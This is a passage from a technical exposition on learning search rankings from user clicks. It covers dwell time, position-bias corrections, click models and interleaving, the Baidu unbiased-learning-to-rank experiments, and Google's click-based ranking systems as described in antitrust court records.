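The most reliable pairs were still not enough to train a good ranking function, probably because gaps of 500 clicks occur mainly on popular queries with an obvious answer. A model trained only on those pairs would therefore be trained on few close comparisons. With more of the pairs, RankNet could learn better rankings than it did from human ratings. Dou and colleagues argue that the experts are partly responsible for the weak agreement. An expert may misjudge what a user was looking for, and a five-grade scale can't record differences between results that get the same grade.

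The click totals contain position bias, though. In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (2006), Agichtein, Brill and Dumais studied major search engine queries for which the first relevant result was in fifth place. Users clicked more on the irrelevant results above it. Engineers can correct for position statistically, but Dou and colleagues used the raw totals.

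### Dwell time and session behaviour

A user's behaviour after clicking gives some evidence about the page itself. The engine can measure dwell time, the interval between the click and the user's return to the results. If the user never returns, the engine needs software in the browser to find out what happened next. A common convention is to count a visit of at least 30 seconds as a satisfied click.

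One way to turn dwell time into preference pairs is to treat a short visit as a rejection. Suppose the user who clicked on results 1, 3 and 7 came back from 1 and 3 within ten seconds but spent three minutes on 7. Result 7 then beats all six results above it, including the two the user opened. The pair "3 beats 2" no longer has much support, because the user rejected both.

Studies reviewed by Joachims and colleagues disagree about how much reading time reveals. Morita and Shinoda (1994) found that it indicated interest in news stories, but Kelly and Belkin (2004) found that it did not indicate relevance in search tasks, because it varied too much between people and tasks. Fox and colleagues (2005) compared behaviour with the satisfaction that people reported while they searched. Session length and the number of results pages in a session helped to predict satisfaction with the whole session.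 For a single result, a combination of signals, including reading time and how the user left, predicted relevance well.

A fixed threshold such as 30 seconds does not account for the variation that Kelly and Belkin found. A reader can find a pharmacy's opening hours in five seconds, and may spend half an hour in the sinus forum without finding anything helpful. Agichtein and colleagues dealt with this partly by measuring how far the length of a visit differed from the average. They also compared the number of clicks a result received with the number expected for its position.

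They collected these signals over eight weeks from users of a major search engine who had agreed to take part, and averaged them for each combination of query and page. They then trained RankNet to find which behaviour patterns were associated with high ratings from human judges. Three versions of the experiment used 1,000 test queries each. The table gives the average share of queries for which the top result was relevant.

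| Ranking | Relevant result at the top |
|---|---|
| Word matching and links | 50.3% |
| The same list, reordered by clicks | 57.7% |
| The same list, reordered by all recorded behaviour | 60.5% |
| Word matching, links and behaviour combined in one model | 62.0% |
| RankNet with hundreds of other features | 59.7% |
| The same RankNet with behaviour added | 62.9% |

Clicks alone produced most of the improvement over word matching, but the other signals added to it. The stronger system gained 3.2 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 31%, which is the weaker system's relative gain on queries with recorded behaviour. Those queries made up less than half of the total, and the stronger system gained 10% on them.

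Most of the improvement came on queries that the original system had ranked badly. On queries it had ranked well, adding behaviour data made the results worse. Agichtein and colleagues suggest that many of these were searches for a particular site, and that the clicks on lower results came from people who wanted something else.

Human judges supplied both the training labels and the test ratings in this experiment, so the gains are gains in rated relevance.

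### Leaving without a click

In the second eye-tracking study, about 40% of queries received no click. The query-chain rule treats such a query as a rejection of the top two results, and the judges mostly agreed. However, the rule applies only if the user searched again and then clicked on a result. Without that later click, there is much less evidence of what the user preferred.

Agichtein and colleagues point out that users can often tell from a result's title, address and summary whether it is relevant, without opening it. A person who wants a pharmacy's opening hours may read them in the summary and leave satisfied. Another may find nothing useful and give up. The log shows the same thing for both searches, no click, and the rules for single queries produce no pairs from either. An engineer who counted every search without a click as a failure would penalise the result that answered the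 first person's question.

The ambiguity also affects experiments. If a search engine starts showing opening hours above the results, more searches will end without a click, even if the change helps users. A later query on the same subject suggests that the user did not find the answer. If there is no later query, the user may have been satisfied or may have given up.

### Surveys

A search engine can also ask users whether a result helped. Their answers can show which users were helped and which weren't, even when their behaviour looks the same. These answers can be turned directly into preference pairs. For example, if 80% of visitors to page A say it helped and 60% of visitors to page B do, A is preferred to B.

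The main problem with surveys is that they collect few answers. Few users are willing to give explicit feedback (Joachims; Radlinski and Joachims). More than half of web queries are unique, according to Agichtein and colleagues, and a survey will collect no answers for most of those.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose each page has 10,000 visitors, of whom 80% are satisfied with A and 60% with B. If 1% of satisfied visitors and 4% of dissatisfied visitors reply, A gets 80 positive and 80 negative answers, or 50% positive. B gets 60 positive and 160 negative, or 27%. Both figures are far too low, but A still ranks above B. An advantage of comparing pages in pairs is that a bias affecting both in the same way leaves their order unchanged.

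The order can change if the bias differs between pages. For example, most dissatisfied visitors to B might leave before the question appears, so that only 1% of them reply. B then gets 60 positive and 40 negative answers, and its share of positive answers is 60%, compared with 50% for A.

A search engine can extend a survey to all its users by training a model on the people who answered. The model learns which combinations of clicks, dwell time and later queries went with a positive reply, and predicts the reply each remaining user would have given. Fox and colleagues built models of this kind from their participants' ratings. A large engine could predict an answer for every visit, but the predictions would carry over any bias in who replied. The model also has to give the same prediction for two users with identical records, even if only one was satisfied. A user who is satisfied but misinformed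 will answer "yes" even when surveyed directly.

### When satisfied and disappointed users behave alike

More data would not necessarily separate such users. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, shows why by modelling a person who searches rationally. The user sees a list ordered by the engine's imperfect estimate of relevance. Inspecting a result takes a fixed amount of time and attention and reveals its relevance. The user can stop at any point and either take the best result found so far or choose an alternative outside the list, such as asking a pharmacist.

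Each inspection has two effects. It may turn up a better result, and it changes the user's opinion of the rest of the page. A poor first result suggests that the others are poor too. Ma proves that the best strategy is to read from the top and stop as soon as

M − m ≥ α + κ

M is the value of the best option so far, including the outside alternative, and m is the user's current estimate of the page's average relevance. On the right, α is how far above average the user expects the next result to be because of its position. The margin κ is larger when inspecting a result takes little effort or the user is still unsure about the page. The user therefore stops when the best option so far is sufficiently better than what the rest of the page is likely to offer.

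This example shows how two kinds of stop arise. Suppose the user expects an average page to have relevance 0 and the top result to be 0.3 better. The outside alternative is worth 0.5, and an inspection costs 0.15. The user is equally uncertain about the page's quality and about how far each result departs from it (both variances are 1), so their estimate of the page shifts by half the difference between the first result's relevance and what they expected. With α = 0.1 for the second position, Ma's simplified version of the rule, which looks only one step ahead, gives a threshold of 1.07.

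| Relevance of first result | Best option so far (M) | Estimate of the page (m) | M − m | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Stops and keeps the result |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Inspects the second result |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 | Stops and leaves for the alternative |

The first and last users both stop after one result, but one has found an excellent page and the other has given up on the list. Ma calls these stops "commit" and "cut-losses". In this example, about 14% of users would stop after one result because it was good, and 21% because it was bad. If the outside alternative were worth −0.5, the share stopping because the result was bad would fall to about 1%. If an engine records only how far people read, its data won't show which situation applies.

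Ma calls a third kind of stop "trust". Users who expect the top result to be much better than the second will inspect it and stop, whatever they find. They may take the result or the alternative, but they had effectively decided before the page loaded to look no further.

The model also predicts that people are more likely to keep reading down the list after a mediocre result than after an excellent or terrible one. Ma uses this to learn relevance from how far down users read. If a user went on to the fourth result, the first three were probably neither good enough to satisfy the user nor bad enough to make them give up.

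Ma trained a ranking function in this way on 1.4 million sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, without using clicks, and compared its rankings with expert grades for 6,985 queries. The function reached a DCG of 9.10 over the first ten results, against 7.60 for a model trained on clicks from the same sessions. The click model was a weak baseline because it treated every unclicked result as bad, but the best click-trained model from earlier work on the Baidu logs reached only 8.48. BM25, a standard word-matching formula that uses no behaviour data, beat all three with 9.54. Ma's explanation is that experts' grades need not match what users privately wanted. The results show that depth contains useful information about relevance. They don't establish that people follow the stopping rule, which assumes that users weigh effort and probabilities correctly and learn nothing from a result's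 summary before inspecting it.

The argument about metrics doesn't require the full model, only that some people stop looking because they have found what they wanted and others because they expect to find nothing. A fall in the number of results people inspect, or in the time they spend, may then mean that the ranking has either improved or worsened.

Improving the ranking can reduce the evidence available. As the order becomes more reliable, more people stop at the first result and fewer look at the lower ones, so the engine is less likely to detect that one of those belongs at the top.

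Ma proposes recording a second event that shows which option the user finally chose, such as a purchase or a completed booking. Shops and hotel sites often have this information, but a general search engine usually doesn't, because people use it for many purposes and much of what they do next happens on other sites. The last click is an unreliable substitute, since the user may have gone back to an earlier result or rejected them all.

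## Correcting clicks for what users happened to see

A click log reflects the ranking users were shown. Suppose result A is ranked first for a query and result B is ranked fourth. Every user looks at A, and 30% click on it. Only a quarter look at B, but 60% of those click on it. Over 100 searches, A gets 30 clicks and B gets 15. A ranking function trained on these totals puts A first again, the next 100 users produce similar totals, and the wrong order looks better supported as the log grows.

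If B had started at the top, it would have collected 60 clicks, and A, in fourth place, only 7 or 8. So whichever of the two starts in first place, with the other in fourth, gets more clicks and stays there. This happens because first place gets four times as much attention as fourth, while B is only twice as appealing as A. In second place, where 80% of users would have looked at it, B would have collected 48 clicks and moved past A. A page that the engine never shows cannot move up this way because nobody can click on it, as Chapelle and Zhang (2009) point out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*.

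### Inverse propensity weighting

Most corrections assume that a user clicks on a result if they look at it and it seems relevant:

P(click) = P(user looks at the position) × P(result seems relevant)

The examination hypothesis treats the probability of a click as the probability that the user looks at a result multiplied by the probability that the result seems relevant to them. The probability of looking is called the propensity, and in the simplest version it depends only on the result's position. The second factor is perceived relevance, since the user has seen only the title and summary when deciding whether to click.

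Given the propensities, the engine can divide each click by the propensity of the position where it occurred. A's 30 clicks still count as 30, but B's 15 clicks count as 15 / 0.25 = 60. These are the totals the two results would have received if every user had looked at both. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) developed this idea into a method for training ranking functions.

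They use the weights and the clicks on an old ranking to estimate how good a new one would be. They measure quality by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. To estimate this total, they divide each clicked result's position in the new ranking by the propensity of its old position, then sum over all clicks.

| Order to be evaluated | Total from raw clicks | Total from weighted clicks |
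|---|---|---|
| A first, B fourth | 30 × 1 + 15 × 4 = 90 | 30 × 1 + 60 × 4 = 270 |
| B first, A fourth | 15 × 1 + 30 × 4 = 135 | 60 × 1 + 30 × 4 = 180 |

Ranking by raw clicks would keep A first, while ranking by weighted clicks would put B first. The weighted total is correct on average because a relevant result with propensity p is clicked with probability p and each click is weighted by 1/p, so its expected contribution is 1 wherever it was ranked. This holds for each search separately, so the method can learn from queries that occur only once. The correction fails for a relevant result with a propensity of zero, because it never gets a click to weight.

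Accidental clicks add noise but don't change which ranking scores best on average, as long as they are equally likely at every position the user looks at. After weighting, they add the same expected amount for every irrelevant result.

Joachims and colleagues adapted the ranking SVM to train a model. Each click produces a set of pairs in which the clicked result should rank above every other candidate page for the query, usually a few hundred. The method multiplies the penalty for violating these pairs by 1/p.

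They tested the method on simulated clicks for queries from Yahoo's learning-to-rank data that had human ratings. The simulated propensity was 1 divided by the rank, and about a third of the clicks fell on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted SVM approached the quality of one trained on the full set of human ratings. The unweighted SVM barely improved, because the extra clicks had the same bias.

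With few clicks, though, the unweighted version did better, because weighting magnifies chance variation. In batches of 100 showings, B's clicks typically vary by about 4 in either direction, so its weighted total varies by about 14. Engineers can limit this by setting a minimum propensity, which is called clipping. A minimum of 0.5 would make B's total steadier but would also reduce it to 30, the same as A's. In the simulations, overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot of harm.

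### Estimating the propensities

The average click rate at each position is a poor estimate of that position's propensity. Better results tend to rank higher, so click rates would fall with position even if users looked at every result. Chapelle and Zhang found that estimates made this way fall too steeply.

A small experiment can separate the two effects. The engine occasionally swaps its top result with a lower one and compares the same result's click rate in both places. If A gets 30 clicks per 100 showings in first place and 7.5 in fourth, fourth place has a quarter of first place's propensity. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying all the propensities by a constant doesn't change how rankings compare. Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, moving the top result to a random place among the first 21. The lowest ratio they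 estimated was about 0.12.

Swaps give some users a worse page. Intervention harvesting can avoid this by using existing logs to find results that have appeared in several positions, for example because two versions of the ranking were running at once.

Other methods estimate relevance and propensity together. RegressionEM uses its current estimates to calculate the chance that an unclicked result was relevant but not seen. In the example, B gets no click in 85% of showings. In 45% of showings (0.6 × 0.75), B would have appealed to the user, but the user didn't look at it. An unclicked B therefore has a 45/85, or 53%, chance of being relevant. The method refits its estimates with these probabilities and repeats the process. The dual learning algorithm alternately weights clicks by propensity to learn relevance and by relevance to learn propensity. A two-tower model, common in industry, trains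 one neural network on the page's features and another on its position, and adds their outputs to predict clicks. The engine then ranks results using only the first network, which estimates relevance.

All these joint methods need some variation in the data. If B only ever appears fourth, its 15% click rate could mean a propensity of 0.25 and a relevance of 0.6, or 0.5 and 0.3, and we couldn't tell which however many clicks we collected. According to Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke's *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), two-tower models need one of two kinds of variation. Either results move between positions often enough to link all the positions, though not every pair has to share a result, or pages with similar features appear at different ranks. The second kind becomes harder to get as engineers add features, because fewer pages closely resemble each other.

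### Correcting pairs

Pairwise training can also teach a model to rank a clicked result above an unclicked one that the user never saw. *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (2020) proposes propensity ratio scoring, which gives more weight to pairs in which the user probably saw the unclicked result. Each pair's weight is the propensity of the unclicked result (the probability that the user saw it) divided by that of the clicked one.

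Suppose clicks on A and B are independent. In 100 showings, about 25.5 users click only on A and 10.5 click only on B, so the raw pairs favour A. Weighting each pair won by A by 0.25 / 1 and each pair won by B by 1 / 0.25 gives totals of 6.4 for A and 42 for B. If every user had looked at both results, 12 would have clicked only on A and 42 only on B, so the weights restore the right order but exaggerate B's lead.

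*Unbiased LambdaMART*, by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and ByteDance, learns its position weights while it trains the ranking function. Each position has one weight for clicks and another for the absence of a click. For each pair of a clicked and an unclicked result, the method divides the LambdaRank loss by the product of the click weight for the first result's position and the no-click weight for the second's. It did well in earlier comparisons, but Oosterhuis (2022) disputes that the theory behind it holds when position bias is substantial.

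### Trust bias

Position can also affect what users do after they look at a result. People are more likely to click on a poor result near the top because they trust the engine. The eye-tracking studies also suggested this tendency, which is called trust bias.

Dividing by the propensity can't correct trust bias. Suppose every user looks at the first result, and a fifth of them click on it even when it's irrelevant. An irrelevant page in first place then gets 20 clicks in 100 showings, and no positive weight can turn 20 into 0. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves this limitation in general and proposes an affine correction, which subtracts the clicks due to trust before rescaling the rest. If a page in first place gets 44 clicks, the corrected count is (44 − 20) / 0.8 = 30. In partly simulated experiments, correcting for both trust bias and position bias produced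 better rankings than correcting for position bias alone.

### Attractiveness and satisfaction

A click model describes how people read a whole results page and infers relevance from their clicks. Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, argued that the attention a result gets depends on the results above it as well as on its position.

Chapelle and Zhang give the example of the query "myspace" in Britain. When www.myspace.com ranked first, it received clicks in 97% of sessions. When it ranked second, below uk.myspace.com, it received clicks in only 11%, because most users had already found what they wanted. From its click rate in lower positions, a model based only on position predicted a rate of 21% in first place, since moving from second to first only doubles clicks for an average query. Chapelle and Zhang's model predicted 95%.

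In this model, the user reads the results from the top and clicks each one with a probability called its attractiveness, which depends on its title and summary. A clicked page has some probability of satisfying the user, and a satisfied user stops. An unsatisfied user continues to the next result with a fixed probability, and a value of 0.9 fitted the data best. The relevance of a result is its attractiveness multiplied by its satisfaction probability.

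For the sinus query, the forum thread might attract many clicks but satisfy few of the people who open it:

| Page | Attractiveness | Satisfaction after a click | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Health service | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The health service scores higher than the forum on satisfaction, although the forum scores higher on clicks. But the model's estimate of satisfaction also comes from clicks. In a simplified version, which assumes that unsatisfied users always continue, satisfaction is the share of a page's clicks that were the last in their session. This version therefore counts everyone who gave up after opening a page as satisfied with it.

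Separating satisfaction from attractiveness at first added little to agreement with human ratings. On 392 queries, the full model reached an NDCG of 0.748 over the first five results, against 0.744 using attractiveness alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The satisfaction estimates helped more when the model also included clicks on other parts of the page, such as clicks on the "next" button, which suggest that the user is still looking. NDCG was then 0.765 with the satisfaction estimates and 0.756 without them. An existing ranking function that used hundreds of other signals scored 0.795.

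Chapelle and Zhang also turned the model's relevance estimates into about 2 million preference pairs. A ranking function trained on these pairs had a DCG only 4% lower than one trained on editors' ratings, and a function trained on a mixture of both kinds of pair did 2% better than one trained on the ratings alone.

The editors and the click model disagreed on 20% of pairs. Some disagreements were about what users were looking for. Editors thought the company's home page was the best answer to "adobe", while most users wanted the download page for Acrobat Reader. Others were about reputation. People who searched for "travel insurance" clicked more on well-known insurers than on the small specialists that the editors considered more relevant.

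### Comparing two rankings on one page

Engineers who only want to know which of two rankings is better can interleave them, merging both into one list and comparing the clicks on each ranking's results, as Joachims did with Striver. In a simple version, they take the best remaining result from each ranking in turn and toss a coin to decide which ranking goes first. Neither ranking gets better positions on average, so position bias largely cancels out and they don't need to estimate propensities.

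*How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims, 2008) compared interleaving with eight absolute measures on the search engine of arXiv.org, an archive of scientific papers. The measures included the number of clicks, how often users reworded their queries and how often they left without clicking. None of the eight reliably reflected the quality of the rankings with the amount of data available. Both forms of interleaving tested gave accurate and consistent results.

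Joachims and colleagues used interleaving to test their weighted SVM on the search engine for scientific articles. It won 87 queries against the engine's hand-tuned ranking and lost 48, with 83 ties. Against an SVM trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95 and lost 60, with 102 ties. The second comparison is better evidence for the correction, because the training data and type of model were the same. However, a win in either comparison means only that the ranking attracted more clicks.

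### The test on Baidu's logs

For years, researchers tested these corrections mainly on simulated clicks, often generated with the same assumptions the corrections make. In 2022, Baidu released records of 1.2 billion real search sessions, together with expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. Baidu's researchers reported that four well-known corrections did no better than training on raw clicks.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt the original experiments. A random ordering of the rated pages scored higher than every model tested in those experiments. The experiments also used propensities from a software library instead of from Baidu's data, and more than 20% of the documents were placeholders with no useful content.

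The researchers removed the placeholders and trained new models on about 1.8 million sessions. They estimated position bias in four ways and got similar answers, with attention heavily concentrated at the top. They then compared six types of correction with uncorrected training, averaging five runs of each. The table shows the DCG over the first ten results, calculated from the expert ratings, for two sets of input features.

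| Training loss | Correction | Language-model features | Word-matching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 7.55 | 6.76 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower model | 7.64 | 6.70 |
| Pointwise | RegressionEM | 7.66 | 6.73 |
| Pointwise | Propensity weighting | 7.44 | 6.72 |
| Listwise | None | 7.84 | 7.44 |
| Listwise | Propensity weighting | 7.89 | 7.52 |
| Listwise | Dual learning | 7.89 | 7.51 |
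| LambdaRank | None | 8.23 | 7.81 |
| LambdaRank | *Unbiased LambdaMART*'s weights | 8.22 | 7.76 |

The largest gain from any correction in the table is about 0.1, and several corrections made the ranking worse. Changing from a pointwise loss to LambdaRank improved the ranking by 0.7 or more. The corrections did improve click prediction. With word-matching features, the average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) fell from 0.247 to between 0.228 and 0.232. The methods apparently learned something about position bias, but this didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to the experts' order.

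BM25 scored 9.54, higher than any model in the table. It was also one of the inputs in the right-hand column, so training on clicks produced a worse ranking than BM25 alone.

The corrections had larger effects when the researchers trained whole language models on the clicks, but they did not always help. With a pointwise loss, the two-tower correction raised DCG from 7.25 to 7.46, but propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30. With a listwise loss, uncorrected training scored 8.48, higher than training with either correction.

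### Why the corrections made so little difference

Hager and colleagues considered six explanations. They rejected the idea that Baidu's users have no position bias, since all four estimates showed it. They also thought it unlikely that the data varied too little to measure the bias. However, the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because results probably changed position for reasons related to the search rather than at random.

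Users may well behave in more complicated ways than the examination hypothesis allows, but correcting for position still helped somewhat in earlier simulations with more complex behaviour.

The test data also differ from the training data. Only 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training clicks. The models learned from results in the top ten, but the experts rated pages drawn from the top thousand, many of them presumably much less relevant. This wider range of pages could also help explain BM25's success, since matching words is a good way to reject off-topic pages, and the models had seen few of them.

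Baidu's existing ranking may also have been so good that its clicks contained little new information. Another possible explanation is that experts and users want different things. If so, a correction could recover users' preferences without scoring better on the experts' ratings. The Baidu data can't show how much each explanation contributes, and the researchers limit their conclusions to this dataset.

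Later work supports some of the explanations. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Dual Learning Algorithm with Listwise Distillation for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, used a separate selection of 485,342 Baidu sessions. Propensity weighting reduced NDCG over the first ten results from 0.497 to 0.468, and dual learning left it almost unchanged at 0.498. Two methods that also accounted for the surrounding results reached 0.502.

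A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), looked at how few results users click. Of the sessions with any clicks, two thirds had one click, and only about 1.2% had more than two. If a page contains five good results, at least three will usually go unclicked, and training will treat them as worse than the clicked ones. The researchers therefore gave less weight to sessions that probably had many good results. This raised NDCG from 0.495 without correction to 0.502.

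Propensity ratio scoring did worst in this test, at 0.409. It assumes that an unclicked result near the top is probably bad because the user must have seen it, but a good search engine usually places results there for a reason. BM25 scored 0.477, below even the uncorrected model. The click-trained models' inputs included a relevance score from a pre-trained language model, so BM25's advantage in the earlier study may depend on which features those models receive.

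Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke offer an explanation of why clicks from a strong production ranking can be harder to correct. They prove that the ranking causes no bias if the new model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the data contain enough variation. Bias arises when the model's errors are related to position. For example, the production system might promote official health sites using information the new model doesn't have. These sites rank high and get many clicks, and the new model wrongly attributes some of those clicks to their position.

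In simulations based on data from Bing, Hager and colleagues gave the production ranking 136 features and the new model only 100 of them. The new model's estimates of position bias were wrong, and the error grew as the order of results varied less. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appeared reduced the error, but only if the engine sometimes varied the order.

Other recent work questions whether one propensity per position is enough. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, correct for differences between users. They prove that their estimator has lower variance than the straightforward approach of calculating a user-dependent propensity each time the engine shows a result. They report that it was effective on two partly simulated datasets and one real one. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased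 Learning-to-Rank* (2026) argues that most methods combine every effect of user behaviour into one propensity, which makes it hard to correct position bias and trust bias together.

### What corrected clicks measure

Even a perfect correction would show only how often users would click on each result if they looked at all of them. Joachims and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because each click reflects the judgment of the person who made the search, whereas an assessor has to guess what that person wanted. The "adobe" example supports their view. But in these methods, "relevance" means the user's judgment at the moment of clicking, which can be mistaken.

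For the sinus query, suppose the pharmacy's page ranks fourth and its promise of quick relief draws clicks from 60% of the people who read it. The health-service page ranks first and draws clicks from 30%. These figures match those for A and B, so an accurate correction moves the pharmacy to the top. Position bias had kept the less helpful page out of most users' sight. Chapelle and Zhang's satisfaction estimate wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a user who believes the pharmacy's promise has no reason to go back and click on another result.

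## How Google uses clicks, according to its court records

Google's engineers have described their aim in much the same terms as the researchers who correct clicks for position. In an internal presentation, *Unified Click Prediction*, Lehman (2016) wrote that several Google teams were trying to work out "what users would click, given a fair opportunity". The presentation became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, as did other slides, testimony from the 2023 trial and evidence from the 2025 hearing on remedies. These records contain many redactions, some slide decks are undated, and most of the experts spoke for one side of the lawsuit.

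### Navboost, Glue and RankEmbed

Navboost records how often users click on each page for a given query. In its opinion of 2 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes Lehman's trial testimony that Navboost is a "memorization system" and can be thought of as "just a giant table". The table holds 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide. According to the court, Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much data.

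The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes of a conversation between Nayak and James Allan, the expert Google relied on at the remedies hearing. According to the notes, Google can use the table to look up either a query's pages or a page's queries, and it separates the counts by location and device type. For the sinus query, the forum thread might therefore have one count for phone users in Ohio and another for desktop users in Texas.

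A table of past clicks is little help with a page that few people have seen. In *Ranking*, an undated internal talk, Lehman said, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." He explained that Google watched how people reacted to a document and memorised their responses. He said this failed and "we look stupid" when a page was new, recently changed or rarely shown.

Glue extends the same idea from web links to everything on the results page, including maps, images and boxes of facts. It logs the query, the user's location and device, what Google displayed, and the user's clicks, hovers and time on the page. On 15 November 2023, the government's expert presented slides that quote Google's expert, Edward Fox, on how Glue works (Oard, 2023, *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*). Fox wrote that Glue converts different kinds of interaction into one common measure. Google can use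 this measure to compare a block of images with a web link and decide whether and where to show the block.

A faster version, Instant Glue, uses only the last 24 hours of logs, with a delay of about ten minutes. A Google document from 2018 gives the query "nice pictures" as an example. On the day of the attack in Nice, most people who typed it wanted news and pictures from the French city, so Instant Glue would suppress the usual block of images.

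RankEmbed is a trained model that turns the query and each page into lists of numbers. It scores a page by multiplying the page's list by the query's list, number by number, and adding up the products. Suppose the query "blocked nose" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a page about nasal congestion becomes (0.7, 0.5), and a page about blocked drains becomes (−0.2, 0.9). The congestion page scores 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86 and the drains page scores −0.16 + 0.54 = 0.38. The congestion page scores higher even though it may contain neither word of the query. Real models use much longer lists.

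The accounts of RankEmbed differ on its training data and its handling of rare queries. According to the court, Google trains it on a redacted percentage of 70 days of search logs, while the notes of Nayak's call mention a sample from a single month. Nayak testified in 2023 that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, "particularly helped with long-tail queries", meaning rare ones, but the 2025 notes state that RankEmbed can perform poorly on them. Both statements could be true if the later version handles rare queries better.

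| System | What it is | Data | What the record states about fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Table of clicks by query and page | 13 months of clicks | Engineers design functions and tune their parameters to raise rater scores |
| Glue | The same for the whole results page | Clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes | It puts all interactions on one scale |
| RankEmbed | Learned model | A sample of search logs, plus rater scores | Google trains it on both, but the descriptions don't specify the loss |

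The record does not show that all of these are pairwise models. Navboost and Glue are logs and counts from which Google derives ranking signals. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) describes most of Google's signals as "hand-crafted". Engineers usually fit a regression to page content, clicks and rater labels, and in extreme cases they pick a curve's midpoint by eye. The notes don't specify whether the regressions use single results or pairs.

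Google's staff do talk about clicks as preferences, though. The slide deck "Google is magical" explains that the ten blue links implicitly ask the user "Which result is best?" and that the user answers with a click. The deck is undated, but it shows a video about Hurricane Harvey, so it must be from August 2017 or later. It also advises designers to build pages from which Google can learn. For example, some fact boxes need an extra tap to open fully. A tap shows what the user wanted if the box names what the tap will reveal, but it is hard to interpret if the box offers only "more".

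### Predict the clicks, then patch the problems

Lehman's *Unified Click Prediction* is exhibit UPX0192 in the case. The slides are undated, but the exhibit opens with an e-mail he sent on 6 June 2016. The slides state that showing results users want to click "is NOT the ultimate goal of web ranking", and list what would go wrong if it were. They don't explain the items, but most of the reasoning can be reconstructed.

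The list begins with low-quality clickbait, whose sensational titles trick people into clicking. The second item is results that have "genuine appeal" but aren't relevant. For example, an article about a singer who cancelled a tour because of a sinus infection may be well written and popular, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether they need antibiotics.

Lehman also warned that such a ranking would "be too forgiving of optionalization", a term the slides don't define. It most likely means treating some query words as optional. A search for "sinus infection antibiotics pregnancy" could then return popular general pages that never mention pregnancy. If many people clicked on them anyway, the clicks would hide that the engine had ignored the most important word.

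The last two items are that official pages would fall in the rankings and pornography would rise. Official pages often have dry titles, and commercial sites can promise more. Pornography can attract clicks from people who were looking for something else, and for an ambiguous query these may outnumber clicks on the intended result.

Even so, Lehman described showing what users want to click as "CLOSE to our goal". He proposed to predict which results users would click, boost those results, and then "patch up problems" with page quality, relevance and optionalization. His speaker's note reads, "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." He added that Google had used this approach for years. His new proposal was to unify different teams' separate click-prediction systems, but the exhibit doesn't show whether Google did so.

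Clicks were attractive mainly because there were so many of them. Lehman contrasted about a million rater scores with about 100 billion clicks. In his example, clicks indicated that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title too low for queries that begin with "dr". A set of 15,000 rated examples contained only a couple of relevant cases, while the click data contained about a million.

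Click prediction also gives engineers a clear target. They train a model on past clicks, then check whether it predicts new ones better than the existing system does. Google received about a billion new examples a day for such tests. Lehman noted that overall search quality is harder to quantify, and that his plan "largely pushed downstream" the need to balance several metrics and intangible considerations.

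This arrangement makes the patches the weaker part of the plan. The engineers who predict clicks get a precise score every day, while those who correct the results must first notice that something is wrong. They are likely to notice pornography or an absurd headline, but less likely to notice the pharmacy page in the sinus example, which is on topic, looks professional and pleases its visitors.

Google's page-quality score is a patch of this kind. It measures how trustworthy a site is and is largely the same for every query. Kim said he had started the team behind it 17 years earlier, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to produce thousands of pages on each topic. He called the score "hugely important even today".

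Nayak was more critical of clicks in 2025 than Lehman had been. According to notes published by the US Department of Justice, he said Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they "are easily manipulated and are a poor proxy for enhancing user experience". He also described an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it. Because of position bias, the signal could have kept a reasonable first result for "currency conversion" above a better second one, so an engineer developed a version that accounted for position.

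Lehman and Nayak agree that Google shouldn't rank by predicted clicks alone. They disagree about how good a proxy clicks are, and the setting may partly explain why. Lehman was trying to persuade colleagues to invest in click prediction, while Nayak was briefing an expert for a hearing on whether Google should hand its click data to competitors. Google still used clicks in ranking in 2025. Kim listed three fundamental signals: links to a page, the words on it, and clicks, by which he meant users' past dwell time on the page.

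### Rater scores as a check on clicks

Google checks its click-based signals against an information satisfaction (IS) score, which it calculates from the ratings of its paid assessors. The version that both experts used at the 2023 trial, IS4@5, covers the first five positions on the page and counts both web links and other features. It gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A result in fifth place therefore counts 20% as much as one in first place, compared with 39% in NDCG.

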